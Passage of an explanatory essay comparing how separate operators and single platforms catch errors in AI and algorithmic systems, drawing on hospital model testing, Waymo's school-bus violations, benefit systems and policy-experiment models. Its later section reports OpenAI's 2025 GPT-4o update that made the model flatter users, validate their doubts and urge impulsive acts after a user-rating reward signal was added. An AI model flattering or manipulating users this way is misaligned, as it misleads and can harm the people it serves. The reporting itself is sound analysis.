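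| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 62% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 31% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 59% | 47% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 43% |
| Customers of the leading records vendor | 69% | 80% | 64% |
| Customers of other records vendors | 53% | 52% | 45% |

Independent hospitals have the most autonomy but do the least testing. The difference between them and hospitals in larger systems grew from 22 to 35 percentage points in a year. Nong pointed out that poorly funded and rural hospitals buy models off the shelf, often designed for patients very different from their own, while richer hospitals can build and test models for their own patients. Poorly funded and rural hospitals are therefore more likely to use a model that fits their patients badly, and less likely to discover the problem.

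The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists possible reasons hospitals don't test, including cost, a shortage of skilled staff, weak incentives and a belief that testing isn't required. In England, people interviewed for Health Education England doubted that every clinic could sustain the work, and suggested that central bodies or local specialists might do it instead.

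The survey probably overstates how much testing is local. Its question covered tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes because its parent company had tested the model on patients in a distant city. About half the hospitals didn't respond in 2024, and 15% of respondents that used predictive AI didn't know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy. The answers also don't show how good the tests were or whether anyone acted on a bad result.

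Hospitals have continued to rely on suppliers. In a newer survey, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found that 74% of hospitals using predictive AI in 2025 had models from their records vendor. By then, generative AI, which writes notes and messages, was more widespread in hospitals than predictive AI. A written summary of a patient's visit is harder to check than a sepsis score, because there is no single outcome to compare it with.

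### Waymo and the school buses of Austin

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, runs a universal platform. It owns the cars, installs their software and decides when to update it. Austin's school district was not a customer and had no settings to adjust. But its buses had cameras that recorded cars driving past while a bus was stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended.

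In September 2025, a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

The Atlanta case prompted Austin's officials to look through their own video. The district's assistant police chief said in Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* that none of their bus drivers had reported a problem. In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

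Waymo's own monitoring had also caught the problem. On 22 September, according to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), it picked up a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. In October, Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had instructions not to block buses and other priority vehicles, but the release changed how they predicted other vehicles' movements. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove off. Waymo corrected the software in every affected car between 5 and 17 November, a speed that few groups of separate operators could match.

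Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November that updates were in place. The district replied on 20 November that five more violations had occurred since then. It demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company could guarantee that they would obey the law. Some cars hadn't received the correction until the 17th, so those five violations didn't prove that it had failed. A violation on 1 December, which the district described in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, was much better evidence that it had.

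Waymo refused to suspend its service during school hours. It said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. The recall formally recorded the update that all the cars had received by 17 November and added no new repair.

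The violations continued. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal accident investigator. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The November correction couldn't have prevented Waymo's violation, because the car had stopped properly and a person had given it the wrong answer.

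The district recorded 19 incidents in the autumn and four more in the nine weeks after the letter, for a total of 23 by the time the NTSB opened its investigation on 23 January (Education Week, 2026). The winter holiday accounts for part of the decline, but the update probably helped. Atlanta's school district had also asked Waymo to stop offering rides when children were travelling to and from school.

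In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair had been adequate. It said most of the incidents had happened after the remedy date (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*), so the recall itself clearly didn't end the violations. That proportion doesn't match Austin's count up to January, so the regulator was presumably including later incidents or other cities. Waymo said it had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, 2026, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). If so, the cars may have improved a great deal, although that period includes the summer holiday and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody reports it.

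The district helped most by checking the repair. Waymo found the software fault through its own monitoring and could correct it without Austin's help. But the company believed its correction had worked, while the district had video of cars still passing buses.

### What local detection requires

Both Michigan and Austin had records of outcomes that the supplier didn't control. Michigan Medicine had the model's scores and its own evidence of who had developed sepsis, so its researchers didn't need Epic's code to check the model. Austin had its bus cameras. Without them, it would have had to rely on its drivers, who had reported nothing.

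The skill needed to catch an error depends on the error. Almost anyone can watch a video and see that a car has passed a stopped bus. Testing a sepsis model requires clinicians who can define the disease and analysts who can link thousands of scores to later diagnoses. This helps explain why a school district could do its own checking while many small hospitals don't.

Both local operators could also make their findings public. The Michigan team published in a leading medical journal, and the district's letter became part of NHTSA's public file. A hospital that does not publish a bad result can still change its own threshold, but it puts little pressure on the supplier.

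The two cases differed most in who had authority over the system. A hospital can raise the threshold, retrain the newer Epic model or turn it off. Austin's school district could only make demands of Waymo and threaten legal action. NHTSA had more power, but the recall Waymo filed with it in December covered a repair that the company had already chosen and installed.

A contract can take away any of these advantages. Suppose one of the fifty states licenses a benefit checker under a contract that keeps all scores on the vendor's servers, so the agency can't match them with later payslips. The contract also forbids the agency to publish performance figures, which stops it from warning other states, and charges the full fee even if the agency suspends the system. Because the contract lets the vendor decide what counts as a defect, the vendor can insist that the product is working as designed.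 To avoid this, the agency would need to negotiate for its own copy of every score, the right to publish test results and suspend the system without a penalty, and a deadline for repairs.

Buyers may find such terms hard to get if changing supplier is expensive. Richwine and colleagues note suggestions that records vendors can restrict or assist hospitals' use of AI from other companies, which would weaken a hospital's threat to buy elsewhere. To address the problem, Singh proposed more regulation, along with open-source models that hospitals can easily test and turn off.

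American law already limits secrecy clauses in health care. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 and the rules that followed it, developers of certified health records software generally can't forbid customers from discussing their experience with it. The law doesn't require developers to fix a poor prediction model, and it doesn't cover the software that states use to check benefit claims.

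## When one place finds an error, do the others learn from it?

Wu and Meyer recount that Texas hired the consulting firm Accenture in 2005 to computerise eligibility decisions for children's health insurance. After a rollout in two counties, the system wrongly terminated thousands of cases, and Texas cancelled the contract in 2007. Indiana began automating its own benefit offices with IBM that October, and its enrolment fell too.

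Indiana could have known about the trouble in Texas, which stopped expanding its system in the spring of 2006, more than six months before Indiana signed with IBM. But Indiana had a different contractor and a different design, which made Texas's failure easy to dismiss, and nothing required Indiana to show that its design avoided the faults Texas had found. The federal government pays for food stamps in every state, so it could compare the two projects, but most Indiana counties had already switched to the new system by the time federal officials recommended a delay.

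Oregon responded differently to a warning from elsewhere. In April 2022 the Associated Press published an investigation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores calls to the child-neglect hotline in the Pennsylvania county that includes Pittsburgh. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had calculated that if the tool alone had decided whom to investigate, it would have selected about two-thirds of the Black children in those calls, compared with about half of the other children. Oregon had used a similar tool, inspired by Allegheny's, since 2018. Within weeks of the story, its child-welfare agency told staff they would stop using the tool at the end of June.

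Oregon's agency said it wanted to reduce disparities in which families it investigated and that the tool wouldn't fit its new screening process, so the news story may only have hastened a decision to drop the tool that was already under way. The research had less effect in Allegheny County, whose tool it examined. The county kept the tool and called the researchers' calculation hypothetical, because hotline staff could overrule the score and often did.

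Oregon could also act easily because it had a replacement ready, a checklist that other states already used. Indiana would have had to give up its contract with IBM and the savings it expected. Acting was even easier for Austin's school district, which searched its own bus video after hearing about a Waymo car in Atlanta. Three cases can't establish a rule, but in all of them how hard it was to act on the news seems to have mattered at least as much as the news itself.

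### Who pays for the experiment?

A warning like the one from Texas exists only because some state went first. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, argued that politicians who want to stay in office have a reason to let others go first. A governor who pilots a benefit checker pays for the pilot and takes the blame if it fails. If it works, other governors can copy it without having taken the risk. Economists call this free-riding, and it may lead states to run too few experiments.

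Callander and Harstad (2015), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, built a model of the problem that also covers which experiments states choose. Two states each pick a design for a new policy. Each then decides whether to pay for a trial of its design. Both see the results, and each finally adopts one of the two designs. The payoff to a state is

u = I − c(y − t) − Jk

where I is 1 if the design it adopts has worked in a trial and 0 otherwise, t is the state's ideal design, y is the design it adopts, and c is the cost of the mismatch between them. J is 1 if the state ran a trial, and k is what the trial costs. Each trial works with probability p, whatever happens in the other state.

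In the paper's numerical example, a trial has a probability p of 1/3 of working and a cost k of 1/4. A state on its own would run the trial, because a one-in-three chance of gaining 1 is worth more than 0.25. Now suppose that its neighbour is running a trial too and that the two states want exactly the same thing. The state's own trial then matters only if it works and the neighbour's doesn't, which has a probability of p(1 − p), or 0.22. That is less than 0.25, so the state waits. The two states together would be better off if it ran the trial, because a second trial is worth 0.22 to each of them, or 0.44 in total, and costs 0.25.

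Differences between the states weaken the temptation to wait. Suppose the designs range from a checker that rarely flags a claim to one that flags claims readily, and the states' ideal designs are a distance h apart. A state will run a trial alongside its neighbour's if

p(1 − p) + p²[c(h − aⱼ) − c(aᵢ)] ≥ k

where aᵢ is how far the state has moved its own design towards its neighbour's ideal, and aⱼ is how far the neighbour has moved towards the state's. The second term is the benefit of a home-grown success when both trials work, since the state can then keep the design that suits it better.

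This gives each state a perverse incentive to choose a design that its neighbour would find awkward to copy, so that the neighbour will do some work itself. The two states would gain most from designs somewhat closer together than their ideals, because either could then use the other's success. In the model they often move apart instead, and each accepts a design it likes less to deter the other from free-riding.

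The table shows the formulas' results for the same example, in which the ideal designs are 0.3 apart and the loss from a mismatch is the square of the distance. Both states run trials in every row.

| Rule for using the other state's design | Distance between the two designs | Expected payoff per state |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible arrangement | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Each state copies freely if it wants to | 0.83 | 0.18 |
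| A central government imposes one design on both after the trials | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| A copied design delivers only 84% of its benefit | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| A state that copies pays 0.067 to the state that ran the trial | 0.17 | 0.29 |

The central government in the third row is deliberately weak. It can't order any state to run a trial, and can only choose between the two finished designs. This power still gives states a reason to run trials, because a state that doesn't may have to adopt its neighbour's failed design. Callander told Andrews (2015) that American policy already works roughly this way, and gave the example of the Affordable Care Act, which adopted parts of an earlier health reform in Massachusetts.

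Imposing one design may also force a state to abandon its own successful one. Callander and Harstad found that leaving states free is better whenever a trial is at least as likely to work as to fail. Imposing a design is even harder to justify with more states, because with n states it can help only when each trial's chance of working is below 1/n, or 2% for fifty states. The exception is a policy where everyone doing the same thing has large benefits, which can make imposing one design worthwhile.

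Paying the state that went first does better than either free copying or a central decision. In the example, a payment of about a quarter of the trial's cost achieves the best possible result. A federal prize for the pilot that others adopt, or a clause in a joint purchasing agreement, could serve the same purpose. More surprisingly, the fourth row implies that states can gain when a copied design works less well than a home-grown one, because more of them then run trials.

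Other models reach different conclusions about the effects of free-riding. Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, found that it can encourage useful variety, because a local government learns more by trying something new than by repeating its neighbour's experiment. *Laboratories of Democracy*, a model of politicians who care about their reputations, implies that decentralisation produces more learning only if the districts are similar enough. Callander and Harstad found that some difference between districts can be better than none. Cai and Treisman (2009) concluded that elections usually produce too much experimentation under central government. The models disagree because they make different assumptions about what motivates politicians, and algebra can't show which assumptions are right.

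For errors in AI systems, the most important assumption in Callander and Harstad's model is that one state's result has no bearing on another's chance of success, so a state can learn nothing from another's failed trial. But other states could learn something from the Texas failure, and if two states use the same vendor's AI model, a fault in one is strong evidence of a fault in the other. Callander and Harstad's model explains why good designs may be scarce and spread badly, but it explains much less about why a warning goes unheeded.

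### Do cities act on their own results?

Other cities can learn from a trial more easily if the city that ran it has learned from it too. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) checked what 30 American cities did after running 73 randomised trials. The trials ran from 2015 to 2019 and tested small changes to letters and emails, such as a simpler notice to people with unpaid traffic fines. A specialist organisation, the Behavioural Insights Team, helped design each trial and presented the results to the city. From March 2021, the researchers contacted every department involved and asked whether it had since used any version it had tested.

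Cities adopted only 27% of the innovations, even though this was close to the easiest possible case. The changes were cheap, the evidence came from each city's own residents, and city lawyers and managers had already approved the wording.

| Type of trial | Adopted afterwards |
|---|---|
| No effect or a negative one | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Positive effect, not statistically significant | 6 of 24 (25%) |
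| Positive and statistically significant effect | 10 of 33 (30%) |
| Tested a new letter or email | 6 of 52 (12%) |
| Tested a change to an existing letter or email | 14 of 21 (67%) |

Whether the change had worked made almost no difference to adoption. The adoption rate rose from 17% for the smallest third of effects to 38% for the largest third, but a gap of that size could be chance in a sample this small. Adoption depended far more on whether the city had already been sending the letter. The 118 experts who had forecast the results expected a gap of about 11 percentage points between existing and new communications, but the actual gap was 55 points.

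DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to inertia. If a city already sends a letter every month, someone only has to change the words. If the letter was new, someone has to decide to send it again, find staff for it and make it routine, and after most of the trials nobody did. The pattern was the same for online messages, so the cost of paper doesn't explain it. People hadn't forgotten the evidence either, since 14 of the 15 staff members who mentioned remembering the results recalled them correctly. City employees said a higher priority from their leaders would help most, and they rated stronger evidence among the least useful options.

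If the cities had adopted every change that worked, the outcomes they were targeting would have risen by an average of 2.70 percentage points. The actual gain was 0.89 points, about a third of that.

Reworded letters are very different from AI systems, but the finding is relevant to how to deliver a fix. Changing the threshold on a checker that already runs every night is like editing an existing letter, while adding an audit or requiring a caseworker to telephone the claimant is like introducing a new one. If the pattern carries over, agencies will adjust existing checks far more often than they add new ones, even when a new check is what would have helped the fruit picker.

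Evidence can persuade a government that had no part in producing it. Hjort and colleagues (2021) told a random selection of Brazilian mayors about research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. When DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed the data, they estimated that the information had persuaded a larger share of the cities that were already writing to taxpayers than of the others, though they note that a different model could explain the same results.

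Someone also has to tell other places about an error. Tyler and Gerken argue that interest groups, activists and funders do most of the work that the "laboratories" story credits to states. For AI systems, vendors also do some of this work, but they have little commercial reason to publicize their own failures. Livermore, in *The Perils of Experimentation*, adds that governments may learn what is politically safe instead of what is good for the public. For example, a cynical official who studied Michigan's recent history might decide not to praise fraud software at a public hearing, rather than decide to test it before using it.

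### China's test sites

A central government can organise the experiments itself, choose where to hold them and make everyone adopt what works. Chinese ministries have for decades tried policies at selected "experimentation points" before deciding whether to extend them to the whole country. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Policy Experimentation in China*, assembled a database of these trials since 1980. Their 2021 working paper describes how they identified 633 experiments, on subjects from carbon trading to farm insurance, from 19,812 government documents.

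The official guidance says that test sites should be fairly representative of the country. For each experiment, Wang and Yang compared average income per head in the chosen places and the places left out, using figures from the year before the trial. The chosen places were richer in 80.7% of the experiments, compared with about half if ministries had picked at random. Political incentives, including local officials' hopes of promotion and ministers' patronage ties, accounted for nearly half of this bias toward richer places.

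Officials also tried harder during a trial. Local governments spent almost 5% more in the relevant policy area during an experiment, especially where the leaders had good prospects of promotion. They didn't spend this extra money when the same policy went national. If a ministry tests a benefit checker in prosperous cities that have each lent the project their best caseworkers, the results will partly reflect the caseworkers' skill.

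Wang and Yang found that the ministries didn't fully allow for this. When a test site received a windfall from land sales during a trial, the policy was more likely to go national, even though the windfall had nothing to do with whether the policy was any good. Once policies went national, they most benefited the regions that resembled the test sites. So a poor county could end up with a policy that had only been shown to work in rich ones.

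Some of this has a more charitable explanation. *Fixed Effects as Generated Regressors* (2026) points out that ministries often use test sites to work out the details of a policy, and that capable local governments are a sensible choice for that. In the trial of catastrophe insurance for farmers, for instance, the central government let local officials decide which farms counted as medium-sized. A favourable site is good for finding out whether a policy can work at all, but bad for predicting how often it will fail elsewhere, which is what an operator needs to know about an AI system.

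The Chinese system is also poor at reporting failures. Of the 633 experiments, 46.1% never became national policy, but the government explicitly cancelled few of them. The others stopped expanding. A province that later considered the same idea might find no official account of what had gone wrong. Wang and Yang contrast their results with work by DellaVigna and Kim, who found only limited signs that the American states that lead on new policies are unusually well off. Independent operators may therefore produce a sample less skewed toward well-off places, even though nobody is in charge of drawing conclusions from it.

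### Can lessons travel too fast?

Suppose caseworkers judge 70% of difficult claims correctly and a new checker judges 75% correctly. A state pilots the checker on 20 claims. The checker has about a 21% chance of getting 13 or fewer right through bad luck alone, which would make it look worse than the caseworkers. If every other state reads that result and drops the idea, the better tool is lost. If ten states had each run a pilot before hearing from the others, the chance that all ten would have been misled is less than one in a million.

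Kevin Zollman, a philosopher of science, simulated this danger in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). His simulated scientists choose repeatedly between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each uses whichever method looks better so far and sees the results of connected colleagues. Fully connected groups settled on a method quickly, but they chose the worse one more often than groups arranged in a circle, where each scientist saw results from only two neighbours. As in Hedden and Raghavan's divided population, some scientists in the circle kept testing the better method after its early results were poor by chance.

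David Lazer and Allan Friedman found a related effect in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007), although luck plays no part in their model. A hundred simulated problem-solvers look for the best combination of many interacting choices. Each copies the best solution among its contacts if that beats its own, and otherwise tries a small change. Well-connected groups improved faster at first, but their members soon all held the same decent solution, which no small change could improve. Poorly connected groups overtook them in the long run. However, when Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) gave groups of 16 people a similar task online, the better-connected groups did better.

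Zollman's result also depends on the settings of his model. Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor reran the model with a wide range of settings in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). Restricting communication helped only when the problem was hard, meaning that the group was small, the two methods were nearly equal, and each test produced little data. Otherwise almost every network found the right answer, and the well-connected ones found it sooner. Early results are less likely to mislead when each test produces more data. If the first state had tried the benefit checker on 1,000 claims instead of 20, the chance of a misleading result would have been less than one in a thousand, and the other states could safely have relied on that result.

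A state agency processes thousands of claims a month, so a lack of data is rarely a reason to keep results from its neighbours. The models also don't count the harm to people while a group decides. Slow sharing is tolerable when one of two decent checkers is slightly better, but not when one is refusing eligible families. States could report errors to each other immediately and still try different remedies. Oregon's decision is a harder case, because the published disparities came from Allegheny's tool and Oregon's had its own adjustment for racial bias. Comparable figures from Oregon would have been a better guide than the Allegheny findings.

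### Local freedom in return for reports

Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel proposed a way to produce such figures in their law-review article *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (1998). They borrowed from manufacturers that let teams and suppliers redesign their own work but constantly compare the results. In their proposal, a national body sets broad goals and local bodies decide how to pursue them. In return for that freedom, local bodies must report what they did and how it turned out, in a form that others can compare. The national body publishes the comparisons, asks poor performers to explain their results, and raises the minimum standard as the best performers show what is possible.

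Under this arrangement, each of the fifty benefit agencies would choose its own checker and threshold. Each would report how many claims it had flagged, how many of those flags a caseworker or judge had overturned, and for which kinds of claimant. Analysts at the centre would see, for example, if seasonal workers won most of their appeals in some states and few in others. The reports would spread local knowledge, as prices do in Hayek's markets. They would also partly solve the free-riding problem, because no agency could get the others' results without supplying its own.

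An airline crash shows what can happen without such a channel. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn those of other airlines. In 1976 NASA began running a national system through which crews report their mistakes in confidence. Regulators generally don't penalise unintentional violations that people report promptly, which gives crews a reason to take part.

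Without that protection, local bodies that report their errors to a centre can distort the reports. Each state already checks a sample of its food-stamp cases and sends an error rate to Washington, with money at stake. The federal government published no national rate for 2015 because it had found unreliable data in most states. In 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million to settle allegations that they had biased their error rates downwards with a consultant's help. Even an honestly reported rate can leave out wrongful refusals, as Michigan's does. Dorf and Sabel expected local bodies and the centre to keep revising what they measure, but that requires somebody to notice that a measure is incomplete.

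### Incident databases and public registers

No existing system for AI does this whole job yet. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, takes its idea from aviation. Its editors collect accounts of harm by AI systems and group those about the same event. The OECD's monitor automatically gathers incidents from the news. Both can help someone find out what has gone wrong with hiring software or facial recognition. An agency about to buy a benefit checker could find the MiDAS and Robodebt cases in an afternoon.

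But these collections depend mostly on journalists, so they mostly contain errors that made the news. They usually don't include the number of cases a system handled correctly, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. They also don't reliably identify the vendor's product and version, the details that would alert another customer. Operators have this information but mostly have no duty to contribute it. The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to regulators, but not to other operators who use the product.

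Public registers list systems whether or not they have failed. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020, and the Dutch government opened a national one in December 2022. Public bodies typically use them to describe what an algorithm is for, which data it uses and how staff supervise it. They seldom publish how often it is wrong or how many of its decisions people have overturned. Registers therefore help with the problem Redden and colleagues had, which was that they couldn't tell how many systems were running, but they are much less useful to an agency that wants to compare its results with another's.

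A register's coverage depends on whether anyone enforces registration. The British government announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to publish records of their algorithmic tools. That November, the Guardian reported that no department had registered an AI system since the announcement. Dozens of records have appeared since then, but outsiders can't tell from the register whether a tool has been left out.

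Naming the supplier, product and version in every register entry would be a small addition that connects the two kinds of list. An agency that found a fault in its checker could then look up everyone else who runs the same one and write to them that day. In the invented country of fifty states, the first agency to discover that its software multiplies August pay by twelve would know which of the other forty-nine to warn. If an incident report were filed under the same product name, agencies considering the software later could find the report too.

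## When does a single platform find and fix errors faster?

On a universal platform, one operator holds all the records and can correct the formula for every claimant at once, so nobody has to look up the other forty-nine agencies. This matters most for errors so rare that a single city might go decades without seeing one.

### Rare errors and the rule of three

Surgeons face a similar problem when they judge the safety of an operation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) warns that a series of operations without a disaster doesn't prove that the risk is zero. If an event hasn't happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without cutting a bile duct can therefore rule out only a risk above about 1%.

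The 3 comes from a short calculation. If each case has a probability p of containing the error, the chance that n cases in a row contain none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 20,000 cases, an operator therefore needs about 60,000 cases. An invented city with 3,000 cases a year would need 20 years, while a platform with 3 million would need about a week.

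*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If 600 of the platform's 60,000 claimants are seasonal workers and the software handles all 600 correctly, its error rate for seasonal workers could still be as high as 0.5%.

Measuring how often an error occurs also takes more cases than seeing it once. The drug study protocol *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation* gives the rate of adverse reactions as 0.079%. At that rate, a study would need about 3,800 patients for a 95% chance of observing one reaction. The researchers plan to enrol 20,000 because they also want to measure the rate precisely and learn which patients are at risk.

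Somebody then has to recognise the error, and a wrongful refusal of benefits looks much like a correct one. If only one in 20 errors leads a claimant or caseworker to report a mistake, the wait for a first report is 20 times as long as the wait for a first error, or about five months for the platform and 400 years for the city.

The platform has this advantage because its records are in one place, and separate operators could get much of it by pooling theirs. If 1,000 cities each handled 3,000 cases a year with the same software, the error would occur about 150 times a year. About 139 cities would see it at least once, but only about ten would see it more than once, so most would take it for an isolated error. Analysts with reports from all the cities would have the same 150 cases as the platform's engineers.

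Large operators have their own problem with rare errors, because they test a model on far fewer queries than it handles after release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. They propose a way to predict failures that a small test would probably miss.

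A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a question that got a safe answer once may still have a small chance p of getting a dangerous one. Jones and colleagues estimated p for every test question and converted it to a score, −log(−log p). They found that the score that only one question in n exceeds rises roughly linearly with log n. They fit the line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger numbers of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

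A city with a few hundred test questions could use the same method, which would reduce the platform's lead. But the method does not work for errors that nobody has imagined, because the tester has to decide in advance which bad behaviour to look for, and the test questions have to resemble those that people will ask.

### Staged release and rollback

A central operator can create its own comparison groups. In a staged release, it gives a new version to a small share of users, sometimes called a canary group, and extends it in steps if nothing goes wrong. In an A/B test, it randomly assigns users to the old or new version, so analysts don't need the parallel-trends assumption that comparing counties requires. If the new version does worse, the operator can restore the old one (a rollback).

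Suppose the invented platform's new version raises wrongful refusals from 2% of claims to 3%. The platform handles about 58,000 claims a week and sends a random 5% of them to the new version. After a week, that version has wrongly refused about 87 people, compared with about 58 if the old version had handled the same claims. A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. The engineers can stop the release after about 29 additional wrongful refusals, instead of the 580 or so that would have occurred if everyone had received the new version. The city with 3,000 claims could split them equally between the versions for a year and find 45 wrongful refusals from the new version and 30 from the old, a difference that might still be due to chance.

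A small first stage protects people, but like a small city, it handles too few cases to reveal rare errors quickly. At 1% of claims, the new version handles 30,000 a year, so an error that occurs once in 20,000 cases could take two years to appear. Staged release is therefore good at stopping common errors, but rare ones tend to appear after most people already have the new version.

The comparison also depends on what the operator can measure in time. If a claimant needs six months to win an appeal, engineers who test a new version for one week can count refusals but can't yet tell which were wrongful. They may then judge the version by something they can measure quickly, such as processing time or customer ratings.

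### The flattering ChatGPT

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, although few operators had more users to test on. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and a single default personality couldn't suit them all. On 24 April the company began releasing an update that made GPT-4o, the default model, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

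OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed its tests. During training, OpenAI rates a model's responses with several reward signals and adjusts the model to produce more of the highly rated ones. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

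The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which didn't include one for sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the positive results and released the update.

Running the same A/B test with more users or for longer wouldn't have helped, because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery. A larger test would have given stronger statistical evidence that users preferred the sycophantic version.

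*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Four said test users were more likely to come back daily to the new version. Three said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss its sycophancy before the release. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account that hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. If the employees are right, people inside the company had identified the error but couldn't stop the release.

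Users complained as soon as the update reached them. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the model was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, and hundreds of millions of people got the older version back without doing anything.

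The older version had a milder form of the same fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to an update from late March to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. He had also received puzzling emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. OpenAI didn't release a less flattering default model, GPT-5, until August.

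This slower failure was common enough for OpenAI to detect. After GPT-5's release, the company examined a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to 560,000 people. At that rate, by the rule of three, a sample of about 4,300 users has a 95% chance of including at least one such person. But until that review, OpenAI's investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, not distress. The 0.07% doesn't show how many people ChatGPT harmed, because some of these users would have been ill anyway and the sample had no comparison group.

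OpenAI also had a commercial reason to tolerate some flattery. The share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success, and the company defended this measure as a sign that people found ChatGPT useful. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Correcting flattery that customers enjoyed might drive them away, a risk the company didn't face when it corrected flattery that annoyed them.

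After the April episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B test results were good. It also admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, so users who noticed a difference had little information about what had changed.

### Three faults at once

One operator may run several systems that are supposed to behave identically. Anthropic serves its Claude models on three kinds of chip, and customers reach them through Anthropic's own service, Amazon's or Google's. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how this arrangement made overlapping faults harder to diagnose.

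On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's software began sending some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, which gave worse answers. At first, 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, were misrouted. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic between servers, and two days later the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. After one request was misrouted, the same user's next request was likely to go to the wrong server too, so some people had persistent trouble while others had none.

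Two other faults began in late August. A wrong setting on servers with Google's TPU chips occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A fault in the program that prepares Claude to run on those chips sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's candidates. Engineers had worked around a related problem in December 2024. In August 2025, believing they had fixed its cause, they removed the workaround, which had been hiding the deeper fault.

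Anthropic used benchmarks, spot checks and canary groups, but these didn't catch the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Complaints in early August looked like the usual variation in feedback. As complaints increased, engineers saw a mix of symptoms that didn't point to any one cause. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, which protected users but made the faults harder to reproduce.

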